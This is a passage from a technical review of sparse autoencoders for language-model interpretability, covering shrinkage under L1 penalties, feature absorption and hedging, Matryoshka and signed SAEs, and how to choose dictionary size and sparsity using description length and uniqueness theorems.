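Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They attribute several problems to using one encoder for all inputs: absorption, one feature splitting into several latents, and latents that are active never or too often. Versions that relied less on a shared encoder reduced these problems markedly. As a compromise, they propose grouping latents by the angles between them, which avoids the full computation of solving every input separately. Chanin tested only a greedy method, which never revises its choices, so both findings could be right. Together they suggest that the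 effect on absorption depends on which inference method replaces the encoder.

The main argument for the simple encoder is still that it needs less computation. Each matching pursuit step takes as much computation as a full pass through a standard encoder, and the steps have to run one after another. Chanin needed about two hours to train a standard SAE. A matching pursuit SAE took about 24 hours, or over 100 without a limit on the number of steps. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes a method that avoids most of the training by building the dictionary from recorded activations. It adds the activations that matching pursuit approximates worst with the atoms collected so far. The method takes about 1% of the time and data that an SAE needs, and it made it possible to build dictionaries for a model with 405 billion parameters on one consumer graphics card, but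 the results are generally somewhat worse.

Another option is to train with a fast encoder and use a slower method only for the activations under study. On a single GPU, Mendoza-Smith measured 2.2 million tokens per second for the encoder of an ordinary SAE with 4,096 latents and 207 per second for orthogonal matching pursuit on the same dictionary. A billion tokens would therefore take the encoder about seven minutes and matching pursuit eight weeks. The gap is smaller when the atoms are very sparse. With d = 7, the encoder was 135 times as fast as matching pursuit. Having matching pursuit pick four atoms per step reduced that ratio to 33 but raised the error from 0.458 to 0.465.

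## How do sparsity penalties distort the features?

The L1 penalty, unlike a count of active atoms, increases with the size of each coefficient. Even a perfect solver therefore returns coefficients that are too small, and it can activate atoms that do not belong in the code. When the dictionary is also learned, the sparsity penalty distorts the atoms themselves wherever features depend on one another.

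### Shrinkage

Take a single atom and an input that contains its feature with strength x. The coefficient z minimises

(x − z)²/2 + λz, with z ≥ 0.

For a feature of true strength x, minimizing the squared error plus an L1 penalty, ½(x − z)² + λz, over coefficients z ≥ 0 gives z = x − λ, or zero if x is below λ. With λ = 0.2, a true strength of 1 is read as 0.8, a strength of 0.3 as 0.1 and a strength of 0.15 as 0. Rescaling the code afterwards doesn't fix this, because weak features lose a larger share of their strength than strong ones. If two atoms with cosine similarity s are both active, each coefficient shrinks by λ/(1 + s), which is more than λ when s is negative.

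An SAE's encoder could output 1 instead of 0.8, but the sparsity penalty makes the training loss lower at 0.8. At the optimum, the residual has an inner product of exactly λ, the penalty strength, with every active atom. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) checked this on an SAE with 24,576 latents that others had trained on GPT-2 with an L1 penalty. The training settings imply a λ of about 2.32, and the median inner product was 2.38.

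### Why shrinkage activates the wrong atoms

Statisticians call the same minimisation the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced for regression in 1996. The regression variables correspond to known atoms, and the lasso selects a variable by giving it a non-zero coefficient. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) showed that the lasso selects wrong variables even when the true effects are strong and the variables are almost uncorrelated, conditions in which many users had expected it to make few mistakes.

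Su and colleagues simulated a signal using 1,000 random atoms in 1,010 dimensions, giving 200 of them a coefficient of 4 and adding noise with variance 1. Ranking the atoms by their least-squares coefficients put all 200 true ones first. The lasso did much worse. As they lowered its penalty λ and more atoms became active, 8% of the active atoms were false when half of the true ones had appeared, and 19% were false when all of them had. Over 100 repetitions, the first false atom appeared after an average of only 32 true ones.

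The problem remains even without noise in the data, because the lasso shrinks each active coefficient by about λ and leaves part of every active feature in the residual, where it acts as noise. If k nearly orthogonal atoms are active in m dimensions, the inner product of this residual with an unrelated random atom is typically about λ√(k/m). An absent atom becomes active when its inner product exceeds λ. Among n atoms, the largest inner product that arises by chance is about √(2 ln n) times the typical one, so false atoms start to appear once k reaches roughly m/(2 ln n).

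For 24,576 atoms in 768 dimensions, this limit is about 38 active atoms, far below the 105 at which exact L1 recovery breaks down. Lowering λ does not move the limit, because the leftovers shrink along with the threshold. It does make the false coefficients smaller, and they disappear as λ approaches 0, which is the case the figure of 105 describes. For 1,000 atoms in 250 dimensions, the estimate gives a limit of 18. This fits a simulation of that size by Su and colleagues, in which the lasso found exactly the right set of active atoms in 75% of trials with 18 active atoms and no noise.

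Penalising L0 instead avoids the problem in principle. Su and colleagues proved that when the effects are equal in size and strong enough, an L0 penalty selects nearly all the true atoms and hardly any false ones. But no efficient algorithm is known for minimising an L0-penalised objective.

### Choosing latents without shrinking them

Statisticians have several remedies for this shrinkage. They can use the lasso only to choose which coefficients are nonzero, then refit those coefficients by least squares. They can also replace the L1 penalty with a non-convex one such as SCAD, which Fan and Li proposed in 2001. The SCAD penalty stops growing once a coefficient passes a certain size, so large coefficients are not shrunk. Hard thresholding goes further and leaves every value above a cut-off unchanged. The main SAE designs of 2024 closely resemble these methods.

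| SAE | Which latents are active | Value of an active latent | Nearest statistical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | those with a positive pre-activation | shrunk by the penalty | lasso |
| Gated | those whose gate opens; only the gate pays a penalty | computed separately, without a penalty | refitting on the chosen support |
| JumpReLU | those above a learned threshold θ, with an L0 penalty | unchanged | non-convex penalty with hard thresholding |
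| TopK | the k largest | unchanged | hard thresholding to a fixed number |

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) writes the JumpReLU function of a pre-activation v as ReLU(v − θ) + θ·H(v − θ), where H is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. With θ = 0.2 and v = 1, this gives 0.8 + 0.2, so the second term restores exactly what the first subtracts. Gated SAEs match refitting less closely, because least squares adjusts all the active coefficients together and so corrects for overlap between atoms, while a gated SAE computes each coefficient separately.

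These rules remove shrinkage, but they don't guarantee the right support. An encoder with tied weights and a TopK rule ranks atoms by their inner products with the input. Statisticians call this marginal regression, and Su and colleagues show that it also mixes true atoms with false ones. Suppose 40 of 24,576 random atoms in 768 dimensions are active with strength 1. The inner products have a mean of 1 for active atoms and 0 for the others, with a standard deviation of about 0.23 in both groups. The 40 largest include only about 33 of the right atoms. A trained encoder may do better, but its mistakes come from the lack of competition discussed in the previous section, and changing the activation function doesn't fix that.

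Each rule also suits some features better than others. According to Hindupur and colleagues, ReLU and JumpReLU latents can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates the inputs that contain it from the rest. TopK latents compete to be active, which allows more flexible boundaries, but TopK uses the same number of latents for simple and complicated inputs.

### Absorption

A sparsity penalty can also merge a general feature with a more specific one, even with a perfect solver and no shrinkage. Suppose a specific feature c occurs only together with a general feature p, and their directions are orthogonal. With one atom for each, an input containing both at strength 1 has two coefficients that sum to 2. A merged atom (p + c)/√2 codes the same input with a single coefficient of about 1.41, which lowers the penalty. Since c never occurs alone, the merged atom can replace the separate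 atom for c, and the latent for p then stays off whenever c is present.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They proved that the L1 penalty falls steadily as the atom for c takes in more of p, while the reconstruction stays exact. Their proof exaggerates the reduction because it allows that atom to grow longer than 1. The penalty then falls by 1 per joint occurrence, compared with 0.59 for atoms of fixed length. Their conclusion still holds, because the penalty also falls all the way to full absorption when the length is fixed.

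One study trained small SAEs on four orthogonal features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When a specific feature occurred only with a more general one, the specific feature's latent absorbed the general feature. Absorption also occurred without a strict hierarchy. When the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time, the general latent's activation fell from 1.00 when the general feature was present alone to 0.67 when both were present.

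Chanin and colleagues found an example in a real model, using an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2. One latent appears to mean "starts with S". The model can spell "short", but this latent does not activate on it. A latent for the word "short" activates instead, and its atom contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced how strongly the model favored the correct letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the atom, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect.

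Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and found more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure is conservative because it counts a case only if the general latent is completely off and a single other latent clearly replaces it. The JumpReLU results show that removing shrinkage is not enough to prevent absorption. In a toy experiment, absorption also appeared with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch. BatchTopK has no L1 penalty, but merging two features allows another latent to be active, which improves the reconstruction.

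Someone who inspects only the strongest activations of the "starts with S" latent will not notice the words starting with S that fail to activate it. This matters most when a latent is used as a detector, for instance of deceptive behaviour, because the cases it misses are systematically those for which the SAE has a more specific latent.

### Hedging

Absorption requires latents for both features. An SAE with too few latents distorts features in a different way, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call hedging. Suppose that a single latent is active exactly when feature f1 is, while a second, orthogonal feature f2 has no latent. With both features at strength 1, the atom that minimises the squared error is the average input with f1 minus the average input without it:

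f1 + (P(f2 | f1) − P(f2 | not f1))·f2.

The atom is correct only if the two features are independent. Otherwise it includes some of f2, with a positive sign if the features tend to occur together and a negative sign if they tend to exclude each other. In regression this is called omitted-variable bias, where leaving out a relevant variable distorts the coefficients of the variables that correlate with it.

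Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on such data and found the predicted pattern. When the features were independent, the latent was correct, but the SAE's constant vector b included f2 with a weight of 0.2, the probability of f2. When f2 occurred only with f1, in 20% of f1's occurrences, the latent was about a quarter as similar to f2 as to f1. When the features tended to exclude each other, the latent's f2 component was negative.

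Reconstruction error causes hedging, so a stronger sparsity penalty often doesn't help. In another of the paper's examples, f1 occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with f2 on 10%. An atom that points exactly along f1 leaves an average squared error of 0.10. Turning it about 17 degrees towards f2 lowers the error to 0.07 without making the latent active more often. A higher L1 penalty removed hedging only when f2 also occurred without f1 and the correlation was weak.

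To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If the old atoms had contained parts of the new features, they should lose those parts. The researchers measured how far the old atoms moved within the space spanned by the new ones, minus the same figure for random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, this measure was highest in SAEs with up to 4,096 latents and fell with width, but was still above zero at 65,536. The result at 65,536 is hard to interpret because trained atoms tend to lie along the directions in which activations vary most, and so do the changes from further training. Some overlap beyond that of random directions would therefore be likely even without hedging.

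In a more persuasive example, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to another SAE, and it came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction represented the HTML attribute "rel", which appears in these links and in others.

When a dictionary has too few latents, they mix features together, which is called hedging. Enlarging the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption, in which the added latents for specific features encode part of what a more general latent would otherwise encode.

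### Which features can survive at an optimum

Signal processing researchers had a way to predict absorption long before anyone observed it in an SAE. In *Dictionary Identification* (2009), Gribonval and Schnass worked out when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the L1 norm. Their condition compares how much a small change in the atoms lowers the norm on some inputs with how much it raises the norm on others. Suppose the atom for c tilts towards p by a small amount δ. To keep the reconstruction exact, every input containing c with strength a needs δ·a less of p. If p is present with a positive coefficient, the L1 norm falls by δ·a. If p is absent, its coefficient becomes −δ·a and the norm rises by the same amount.

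For orthogonal features with positive strengths, the true atoms are therefore stable against this tilt only if c occurs more often without p than with it, weighted by strength. If the coefficients of p are as often negative as positive, the changes on inputs containing p cancel out, so the tilt brings no gain. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) summarises Gribonval and Schnass's result for random coefficients of this kind. For a square dictionary with n atoms, the true solution is very likely a local minimum once the data include on the order of (n·log n)/ρ vectors, where ρ is the probability that an atom is active. The paper also extends the theory to overcomplete dictionaries.

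Garfinkle and Hillar's uniqueness theorem also excludes hierarchies, because every support that contains the child also contains the parent. Chanin and colleagues cite other work on sparse coding in their paper on absorption, but neither of these results. They overlooked the theory that most directly predicts their finding, although no one had worked out that theory for hierarchies, and the positive results for random data gave little reason to expect a problem.

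Dorrell made the connection in 2026, adapting the conditions to non-negative codes with a constant vector b. For two latents i and j whose atoms have cosine similarity s, one of his conditions is that

on some input where i is off, the activation of j reaches at least 1 − s times its average.

The average is over all inputs, including those where j is off. If j is a child of i in a strict hierarchy, j never activates while i is off, so the condition can hold only for s = 1, when the two atoms are identical. An optimum therefore cannot include both a "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent if each activates exactly when its concept is present.

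The SAE can solve this by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed, which is called feature splitting. Breeds are mutually exclusive, and mutually exclusive latents with orthogonal atoms pass the test as long as all of them are sometimes off together. Absorption also makes the latents mutually exclusive, but it keeps a general latent for dogs that are not labradors. Splitting a concept is therefore not evidence that the network lacks the general concept.

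The second condition is that an optimal dictionary can leave a missing feature in the residual only if that feature varies enough while each latent is off. A missing "labrador" feature doesn't meet this condition if the dictionary has a "dog" latent, because "labrador" is never active while "dog" is off. The "dog" atom then has to include part of the labrador direction. This is hedging again, derived from the full objective instead of a one-latent example.

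Dorrell tested the conditions on the GPT-2 SAE with text like its training data. None of the 14 million pairs of sufficiently active latents violated the pairwise condition. But the test is easy to pass. A latent that is active on 1% of tokens, always at the same strength, reaches 100 times its average whenever it activates, so a single exception to a hierarchy is enough for a pair to pass. The result rules out strict hierarchies between latents but provides little evidence about near-hierarchies. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, and they describe ideal dictionary learning, without the limits of an SAE's encoder.

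They began to fail on data far from the training set. English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. A latent that responds to foreign words in English text, for example, is active almost everywhere in French text, so some grammar latents now activate only while it is on. These hierarchies did not exist in the training data. Dorrell also applied the SAE to activations from other layers:

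| Layer of GPT-2 | Share of variance unexplained | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

The pairwise test is less sensitive at detecting changes than the ordinary reconstruction error, which roughly doubles at layers 7 and 9 while the test still finds nothing. But the test, unlike the reconstruction error, identifies the latents whose relationship has changed.

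### Why latents come in opposed pairs

The same theory explains why an L1 penalty can split one direction of variation between two opposed latents when latents must be non-negative. Suppose the data vary along one direction, with values v, and let b be the value at which both latents are zero. One latent codes the distance |v − b| for values above b, and the other, with the opposite atom, codes it for values below b. The L1 penalty is then proportional to the sum of these distances, which is smallest when b is the median. If more than half of the values equal the minimum, the median is also the minimum, so one latent is enough. Otherwise, the optimum has two opposed latents, each active on at most half of the data.

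Dorrell proved this for small λ and compared the result with latents that Sun and colleagues reported in Gemma 2 in 2025. Those latents activated on 10–50% of tokens and formed opposed pairs, which disappeared when the SAE could use negative coefficients. Such a pair can therefore be a single variable that the SAE had to split at the median, whether or not the meaning changes there.

### Trees and nested dictionaries

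One remedy for absorption is to choose a penalty that increases only slightly when a general atom is used alongside specific ones. Tree-structured sparsity arranges the atoms in a tree and favours codes in which an atom is active only if its parent is. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues published efficient algorithms for it in 2011. A common version of the penalty groups each atom with all its descendants, takes the square root of the sum of squared coefficients in each group, and adds up the results.

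For p and c, the separate code then has a penalty of √(1 + 1) + 1 = 2.41. Full absorption has a penalty of 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83, because the merged atom takes the child's place in the tree and its coefficient is counted twice. This reverses the order of the two solutions, but an intermediate solution has the lowest penalty, 2.30. In it, the child's atom leans about 17 degrees towards the parent, and the parent's coefficient drops to 0.69 whenever the child is present. The parent no longer disappears, but its strength is still wrong. Jenatton and colleagues also allowed a version that uses the largest coefficient in each group, which does not tilt the child's atom towards the parent when the two features are equally strong.

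The method requires a tree before training starts, and nobody has one for the features of a language model. Chanin and colleagues listed this work in 2024 as a possible solution to absorption.

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, do not need a tree. They order the latents and train several nested dictionaries at once. The first dictionary might contain the first 128 latents, the second the first 512, and so on. Each has to reconstruct the input on its own, and training minimizes the sum of their losses. Suppose the first dictionary has a latent for p but none for c. On an input containing both features, its squared error is 1 if that latent is active, but 2 if the latent stays off because a later one has absorbed p. General latents therefore have to remain active to keep the earlier dictionaries' losses low.

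But each inner level is also a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs hedge. The latent for p can bring its error below 1 by including part of the directions of children that have no latent of their own at that level. Chanin and colleagues describe Matryoshka SAEs as trading absorption for hedging. They noticed that absorption adds a negative component of the child to the parent's encoder weights, while hedging adds a positive one, and tried to make the two cancel by giving the inner levels less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents.

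Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 32,768 latents in five nested levels, weighting each level's loss at a fixed fraction of the next larger level's. A fraction of about 0.75 did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on feature splitting, classification with a few latents, and a test of targeted interventions. Higher fractions did better on another intervention test, which should measure much the same thing, and they could not explain the difference. They also show that one weight cannot always balance every parent-child pair, since the right value depends on how often the two occur together. The method therefore reduces the average distortion but leaves individual latents with errors in either direction.

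### Signed codes

Opposed pairs are unnecessary if coefficients can be negative, as in classical sparse coding. Nelson and colleagues found that signed codes make separate training runs agree better, and they may also need fewer latents. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) built a gated SAE whose latents can take either sign. They compared 16,384 signed latents with 32,768 ordinary ones at three places in each of two language models. With 64 active latents per token, the difference in the share of variance explained ranged from −0.008 to +0.022.

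Halving the dictionary is less striking than it sounds, because many of the ordinary latents never activated. On one set of activations from the model SmolLM3-3B, about 83% of the ordinary latents were dead, leaving roughly 5,600, while almost all of the signed latents were in use. The signed SAE therefore had more live latents on these activations, despite its smaller dictionary. It also did better on them than an ordinary gated SAE of the same nominal width, so the sign does seem to help training use the dictionary.

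In a blinded audit, Wieciech and colleagues found that the two sides of a signed latent rarely had meanings that a judge could name as opposites. The same was true of opposed pairs of ordinary latents. Changing a signed latent did push the model's behaviour in two directions, so the axis has causal effects even without a clear name. A signed latent can also combine two unrelated features that never occur together, one on each side. A single atom can represent both without loss if their directions are exactly opposite, but if the directions are orthogonal, the best shared atom loses half of their squared length. An SAE with too few latents may combine features despite some of this loss, which produces a latent with two meanings.

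Signed codes can also make absorption easier. Suppose that 100 inputs contain c and 80 of them also contain p, all at strength 1. With separate atoms, the total L1 norm of the coefficients is 180. If the merged atom (p + c)/√2 replaces the atom for c, each of the 80 joint inputs has an L1 norm of 1.41. A signed code can still represent c alone as 1.41 times the merged atom minus p, with an L1 norm of 2.41. The total is then about 161, so the L1 penalty favors the merged atom even though c occurs alone in 20 inputs. A non-negative code cannot subtract p, so it would reconstruct those 20 inputs with some error. When reconstruction has to be exact, full absorption can therefore occur in a non-negative code only in a strict hierarchy, where c never appears without p. In a signed code, it can also occur when the two features merely appear together most of the time. Wieciech and colleagues state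 that their method does not address absorption or hedging.

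## How many features, and how sparse a code, should one choose?

Training an SAE requires choosing how many latents it has (n) and how many of them may be active on one input (k), with k set either directly or through a sparsity penalty. This is a model selection problem, and reconstruction error alone cannot determine the choice, because the lowest achievable error never rises as either number grows. A dictionary of n atoms is a special case of one with n + 1 atoms in which one atom is unused, and a code with k active atoms is a special case of one that allows k + 1. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, start from this nesting of models. They note that published applications often chose both numbers by cross-validation or ad hoc rules.

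Measuring the error on held-out data shows whether a dictionary has memorised its training set, but it can't be used to choose k. Each held-out input gets its own code, so more active atoms reduce the error there too. A better criterion is held-out likelihood, the probability that the whole model, including its assumptions about the coefficients, assigns to new data. Superfluous atoms lower it by spreading probability over inputs that never occur. Michael Lewicki and Terrence Sejnowski compared dictionaries by an approximate likelihood in 2000. In 2007, Berkes, Turner and Sahani used Bayesian model selection on natural images and found that extremely sparse coefficients fitted best, with an only modestly overcomplete dictionary.

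Twofold overcomplete dictionaries of image patches contain mostly Gabor functions, short wave-like patterns that respond to edges. In 2009, Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland found that new families of atoms appeared as they increased either the overcompleteness or the sparsity. *Highly overcomplete sparse coding* (Olshausen, 2013) reported further new types at nearly tenfold overcompleteness. The larger dictionaries represented images with a lower L1 norm at the same accuracy, but improved denoising only modestly. A small dictionary can therefore miss whole kinds of structure, even when a larger one brings little practical gain.

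### Counting bits

Minimum description length (MDL) expresses the trade-off in bits. It selects the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data, including the description of the model itself. Ramírez and Sapiro describe an image by the dictionary, the codes of its patches and the remaining errors. To specify which k of n atoms are active, they use log₂ n bits to state k and log₂ (n choose k) bits to identify the atoms. The signs and sizes of the coefficients require further bits.

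Their coding algorithm changes one coefficient at a time and stops when the total length no longer falls, so k can differ from patch to patch. They choose n in a similar way, either by adding atoms to an empty dictionary or by pruning the least used atoms from a large one. On the standard test image "Boats", pruning left 170 atoms and a length of 5.13 bits per pixel. Two versions of the growing method stopped at 34 atoms (5.19 bits) and 20 atoms (5.22 bits). An eightfold difference in size changed the length by less than 2%. MDL gives a definite dictionary size here, but the optimum is so flat that the size depends largely on the search method.

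Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, brought the criterion to SAEs and cite Ramírez and Sapiro. They compare SAEs with the same reconstruction error and ignore the cost of the dictionary, which leaves about

k(B + log₂ n) bits per input,

where B is the number of bits for one coefficient. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and B = 7, this gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

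At the sparse extreme, every possible text of 128 tokens has its own atom and k is 1. Naming one of the 50,257¹²⁸ atoms takes 1,999 bits, and the formula's other term adds 7, for a total of about 2,006 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993, which is the product of the two terms instead of their sum. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest description of the three, but its advantage over the sparse extreme is much smaller than they report.

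Under this formula, doubling the dictionary size n adds one bit per active latent, or 65 bits in this example, so the larger SAE is worth using only if it reaches the same error with about three fewer active latents. The formula ignores the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself, which is reasonable at this scale. By Ramírez and Sapiro's precision rule, describing 25,000 atoms adds about half a bit per token when spread over 500 million tokens. Their way of coding the support would make a bigger difference, reducing the total from 1,405 bits to about 1,117, because it does not record the order of the active latents.

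In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) object that this method cannot choose k for a given n, because it can only compare SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction errors. Ramírez and Sapiro's original version does not have this limitation, since it also counts the bits needed to encode the error. If the error is Gaussian and spread evenly over 768 dimensions, cutting the unexplained variance from 10% to 7% saves about 198 bits, enough to encode nine more active latents at 21.6 bits each.

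A short description of the activations need not explain them. The input text, for example, takes under 16 bits per token, and anyone with the model can recompute the activations from it. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such descriptions by also requiring independent additivity, which means that one can understand each latent separately and add the explanations together. They trained SAEs of different widths to the same error on images of handwritten digits, and the shortest description came from latents resembling pen strokes. In narrower SAEs, the latents resembled small fragments or dense patterns, and in wider ones they were close to whole memorised digits.

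### Unused and duplicate atoms

A dictionary can contain more atoms than are used, and unused atoms tend to stay unused. The 2006 K-SVD algorithm therefore replaced rarely used atoms with the data vectors that the current dictionary represented worst. It did the same with one of any two atoms that became too similar.

Neural models used homeostatic rules instead. In Peter Földiák's 1990 network, a neuron raised its threshold if it fired more often than a target rate and lowered it if it fired less often. Olshausen and Field adjusted the lengths of their atoms to give all coefficients about the same variance. Equal activity is a reasonable aim for image patches, where an edge is about as likely in one position as in another. It suits language poorly because features of language differ enormously in frequency. A strict rule would favour splitting common features and merging rare ones.

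SAE researchers call unused latents dead. Among Anthropic's 2024 SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. Bricken and colleagues had already used a remedy very close to K-SVD's, periodically resetting dead latents during training to point towards inputs that the SAE reconstructed poorly. Later designs often add an auxiliary loss that gives inactive latents a gradient by training them to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

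Dead latents may also mean that the dictionary is too large. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) as observing that the number of dead latents starts to rise beyond a certain width. In their own experiments, the description length began to increase at about the same point, though they did not test this systematically. *Med-SegLens* (2026) compared SAEs on a medical imaging model with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as dimensions. The smallest SAE had broad latents, the largest had fragmented features and many dead latents, and the authors preferred the middle size. But dead latents can also result from poor training, so counting the live ones does not show how many features the network has.

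Duplicates are harder to notice because they remain active. An L1 penalty does not discourage them, because if two atoms are identical, coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same reconstruction and the same L1 norm as 1 and 0. An L0 count favours using only one of the two. Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011), in *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, described a related redundancy, in which dictionaries repeat much the same edge detector at many positions, scales and orientations. Their alternative learned one edge detector and handled those variations separately, and it outperformed standard sparse coding. The repeated atoms are different vectors, so a test for similar directions would not find most of them.

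### How features split as dictionaries grow

Bricken and colleagues observed feature splitting when they compared SAEs of different sizes. A latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three latents: one for digits, one for letters and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Some splits reveal a real distinction, but the larger SAEs also had dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts.

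In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the small SAE had been missing information, while others mostly repeated what its latents already represented. The researchers also trained SAEs on the atoms of other SAEs, which decomposed a latent for Einstein, for example, into latents for scientists, Germany and famous people. They concluded that small SAEs are incomplete and that the latents of large ones are not basic units, so no dictionary size gives a canonical list of features.

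Description length can decide whether a given split is worthwhile. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two on-or-off features, A and B. An SAE can use one latent for each, or three latents that never occur together: A alone, B alone, and both. The split version always has the lower average L0. To compare the lengths, let A and B each be present in 10% of inputs and code every latent separately:

| How often A and B occur together | Two latents | Three latents |
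|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits |
| 5% of inputs | 0.938 bits | 0.859 bits |

The lengths are equal when the features occur together in about 2.5% of inputs, a correlation of only 0.16. MDL therefore prevents some splitting but still favours it for mildly correlated features. This preference also depends on coding the latents separately. Both versions distinguish the same four cases, so a code that used the dependence between latents would be equally long for both. The criterion favours independent latents, which need not match how the network represents A and B.

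### When the code is too sparse

Many SAE papers treat k as a free choice and plot reconstruction error against sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that a wrong k changes the atoms the SAE learns. Suppose that features f1 and f2 are orthogonal, each has strength 1 when present, and only one latent may be active. With the correct atoms, an input containing both features has a squared error of 1. Turning the second atom by a small angle θ towards f1 reduces the error on joint inputs to 1 − sin 2θ, a drop of about 2θ, and raises the error on inputs with f2 alone by only about θ². A small enough turn therefore reduces the total error, however rare the joint inputs are. This is the same mechanism as hedging, except that the SAE has too few active latents rather than too few latents in total.

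Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when k is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error. In one experiment, an average of two out of five features were active at a time, and feature 1 was positively correlated with the other four. They started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed only 1.8 active latents on average. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of feature 1. When the correlations were negative, the component was negative too. These four latents did not mix with one another, because their features were uncorrelated.

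They then used 50 features with an average of 11 active. An SAE with k = 11 learned all of them. At k = 18 many latents were still correct, but at k = 5 every latent mixed several features. Yet the k = 5 SAE had a lower error (2.73) than the correct dictionary at the same sparsity (4.88), so a plot of error against sparsity would make the wrong dictionary look better. SAEs that started training with k too high still found the correct features when k was lowered to 11, but those that started with k too low did not fully recover.

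Chanin and Garriga-Alonso choose k without knowing the features by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of atoms. Atoms that have absorbed parts of the same features should be more similar, and in the synthetic data this average was lowest at the true k. They also measured it in SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The average rose sharply when the number of active latents fell below about 200, and classifiers that used only a few latents worked best near that number. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents.

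For some layers of Gemma, however, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range above that point. The measure is therefore better for ruling out values that are too low than for finding the right one. There may also be no single right value. At k = 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, which would happen if different latents need different thresholds.

### The atomic theory

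Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more optimistic account of splitting. They assume that a model's representations are exactly of the form x = Az, where A has M atoms and each code z is non-negative with at most K active entries. They ask whether a dictionary with a different size and sparsity could describe the same representations. They require every dictionary D they consider, with sparsity k, to satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property, which means that D cannot shrink any vector with up to 2k non-zero entries by more than a fixed factor.

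They also assume that every set of K atoms occurs together, with strengths varied enough that no finite collection of smaller subspaces contains the resulting codes. By their uniqueness theorem, no other exact dictionary has M atoms and sparsity K, and none is sparser. The theorem also implies that any exact dictionary with fewer than M atoms must sometimes use at least 2K of them.

The three atoms d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8) illustrate the last part. If each input is a multiple of one atom, then K = 1. Without d3, the dictionary still describes every input exactly, but inputs along d3 need two atoms instead of one. To prove the general case, Peng and colleagues link each true atom to the atoms in a rival dictionary that reconstruct it. If the rival codes use fewer than 2K atoms, every group of true atoms is linked to at least as many rival atoms. By Hall's theorem, each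 true atom can then be paired with a different rival atom, so the rival dictionary cannot be smaller than the true one.

Peng and colleagues cite earlier uniqueness theorems by Aharon and colleagues, Hillar and Sommer, and Garfinkle and Hillar, but those theorems did not compare dictionaries across sizes and sparsities in this way. The new theorem keeps a demanding condition from that work, that every possible combination of K atoms must occur, so it also excludes strict hierarchies.

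### Common features first

Real SAEs have too few latents and reconstruct imperfectly, so Peng and colleagues prove a second result, the recovery principle. Let p_i be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms except the m most common. Take any dictionary of m atoms whose codes have at most K active entries and whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It approximately recovers both the direction and the activations of every atom with

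p_i ≥ C·T(m),

where the constant C does not depend on m or M. A larger dictionary leaves less in T(m), so the guarantee extends to rarer features.

The argument starts with a dictionary of the m most common true atoms. This dictionary makes errors only on inputs that contain rarer atoms, so the best possible error is at most proportional to T(m). A dictionary that misrepresented an atom with a frequency much higher than T(m) would have a larger error. The hardest step is proving that a dictionary with a small error must contain the right atoms. To do this, Peng and colleagues use the isometry condition to find regions where the learned code keeps the same support, then intersect the recovered subspaces, as older proofs did.

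The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as i^(−α) with α above 1, the number of atoms the guarantee covers is proportional to m^(1 − 1/α). For α = 1.6 and m = 4,096, m^(1 − 1/α) is only about 23, which must still be multiplied by an unknown constant. In simulations with this α, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms.

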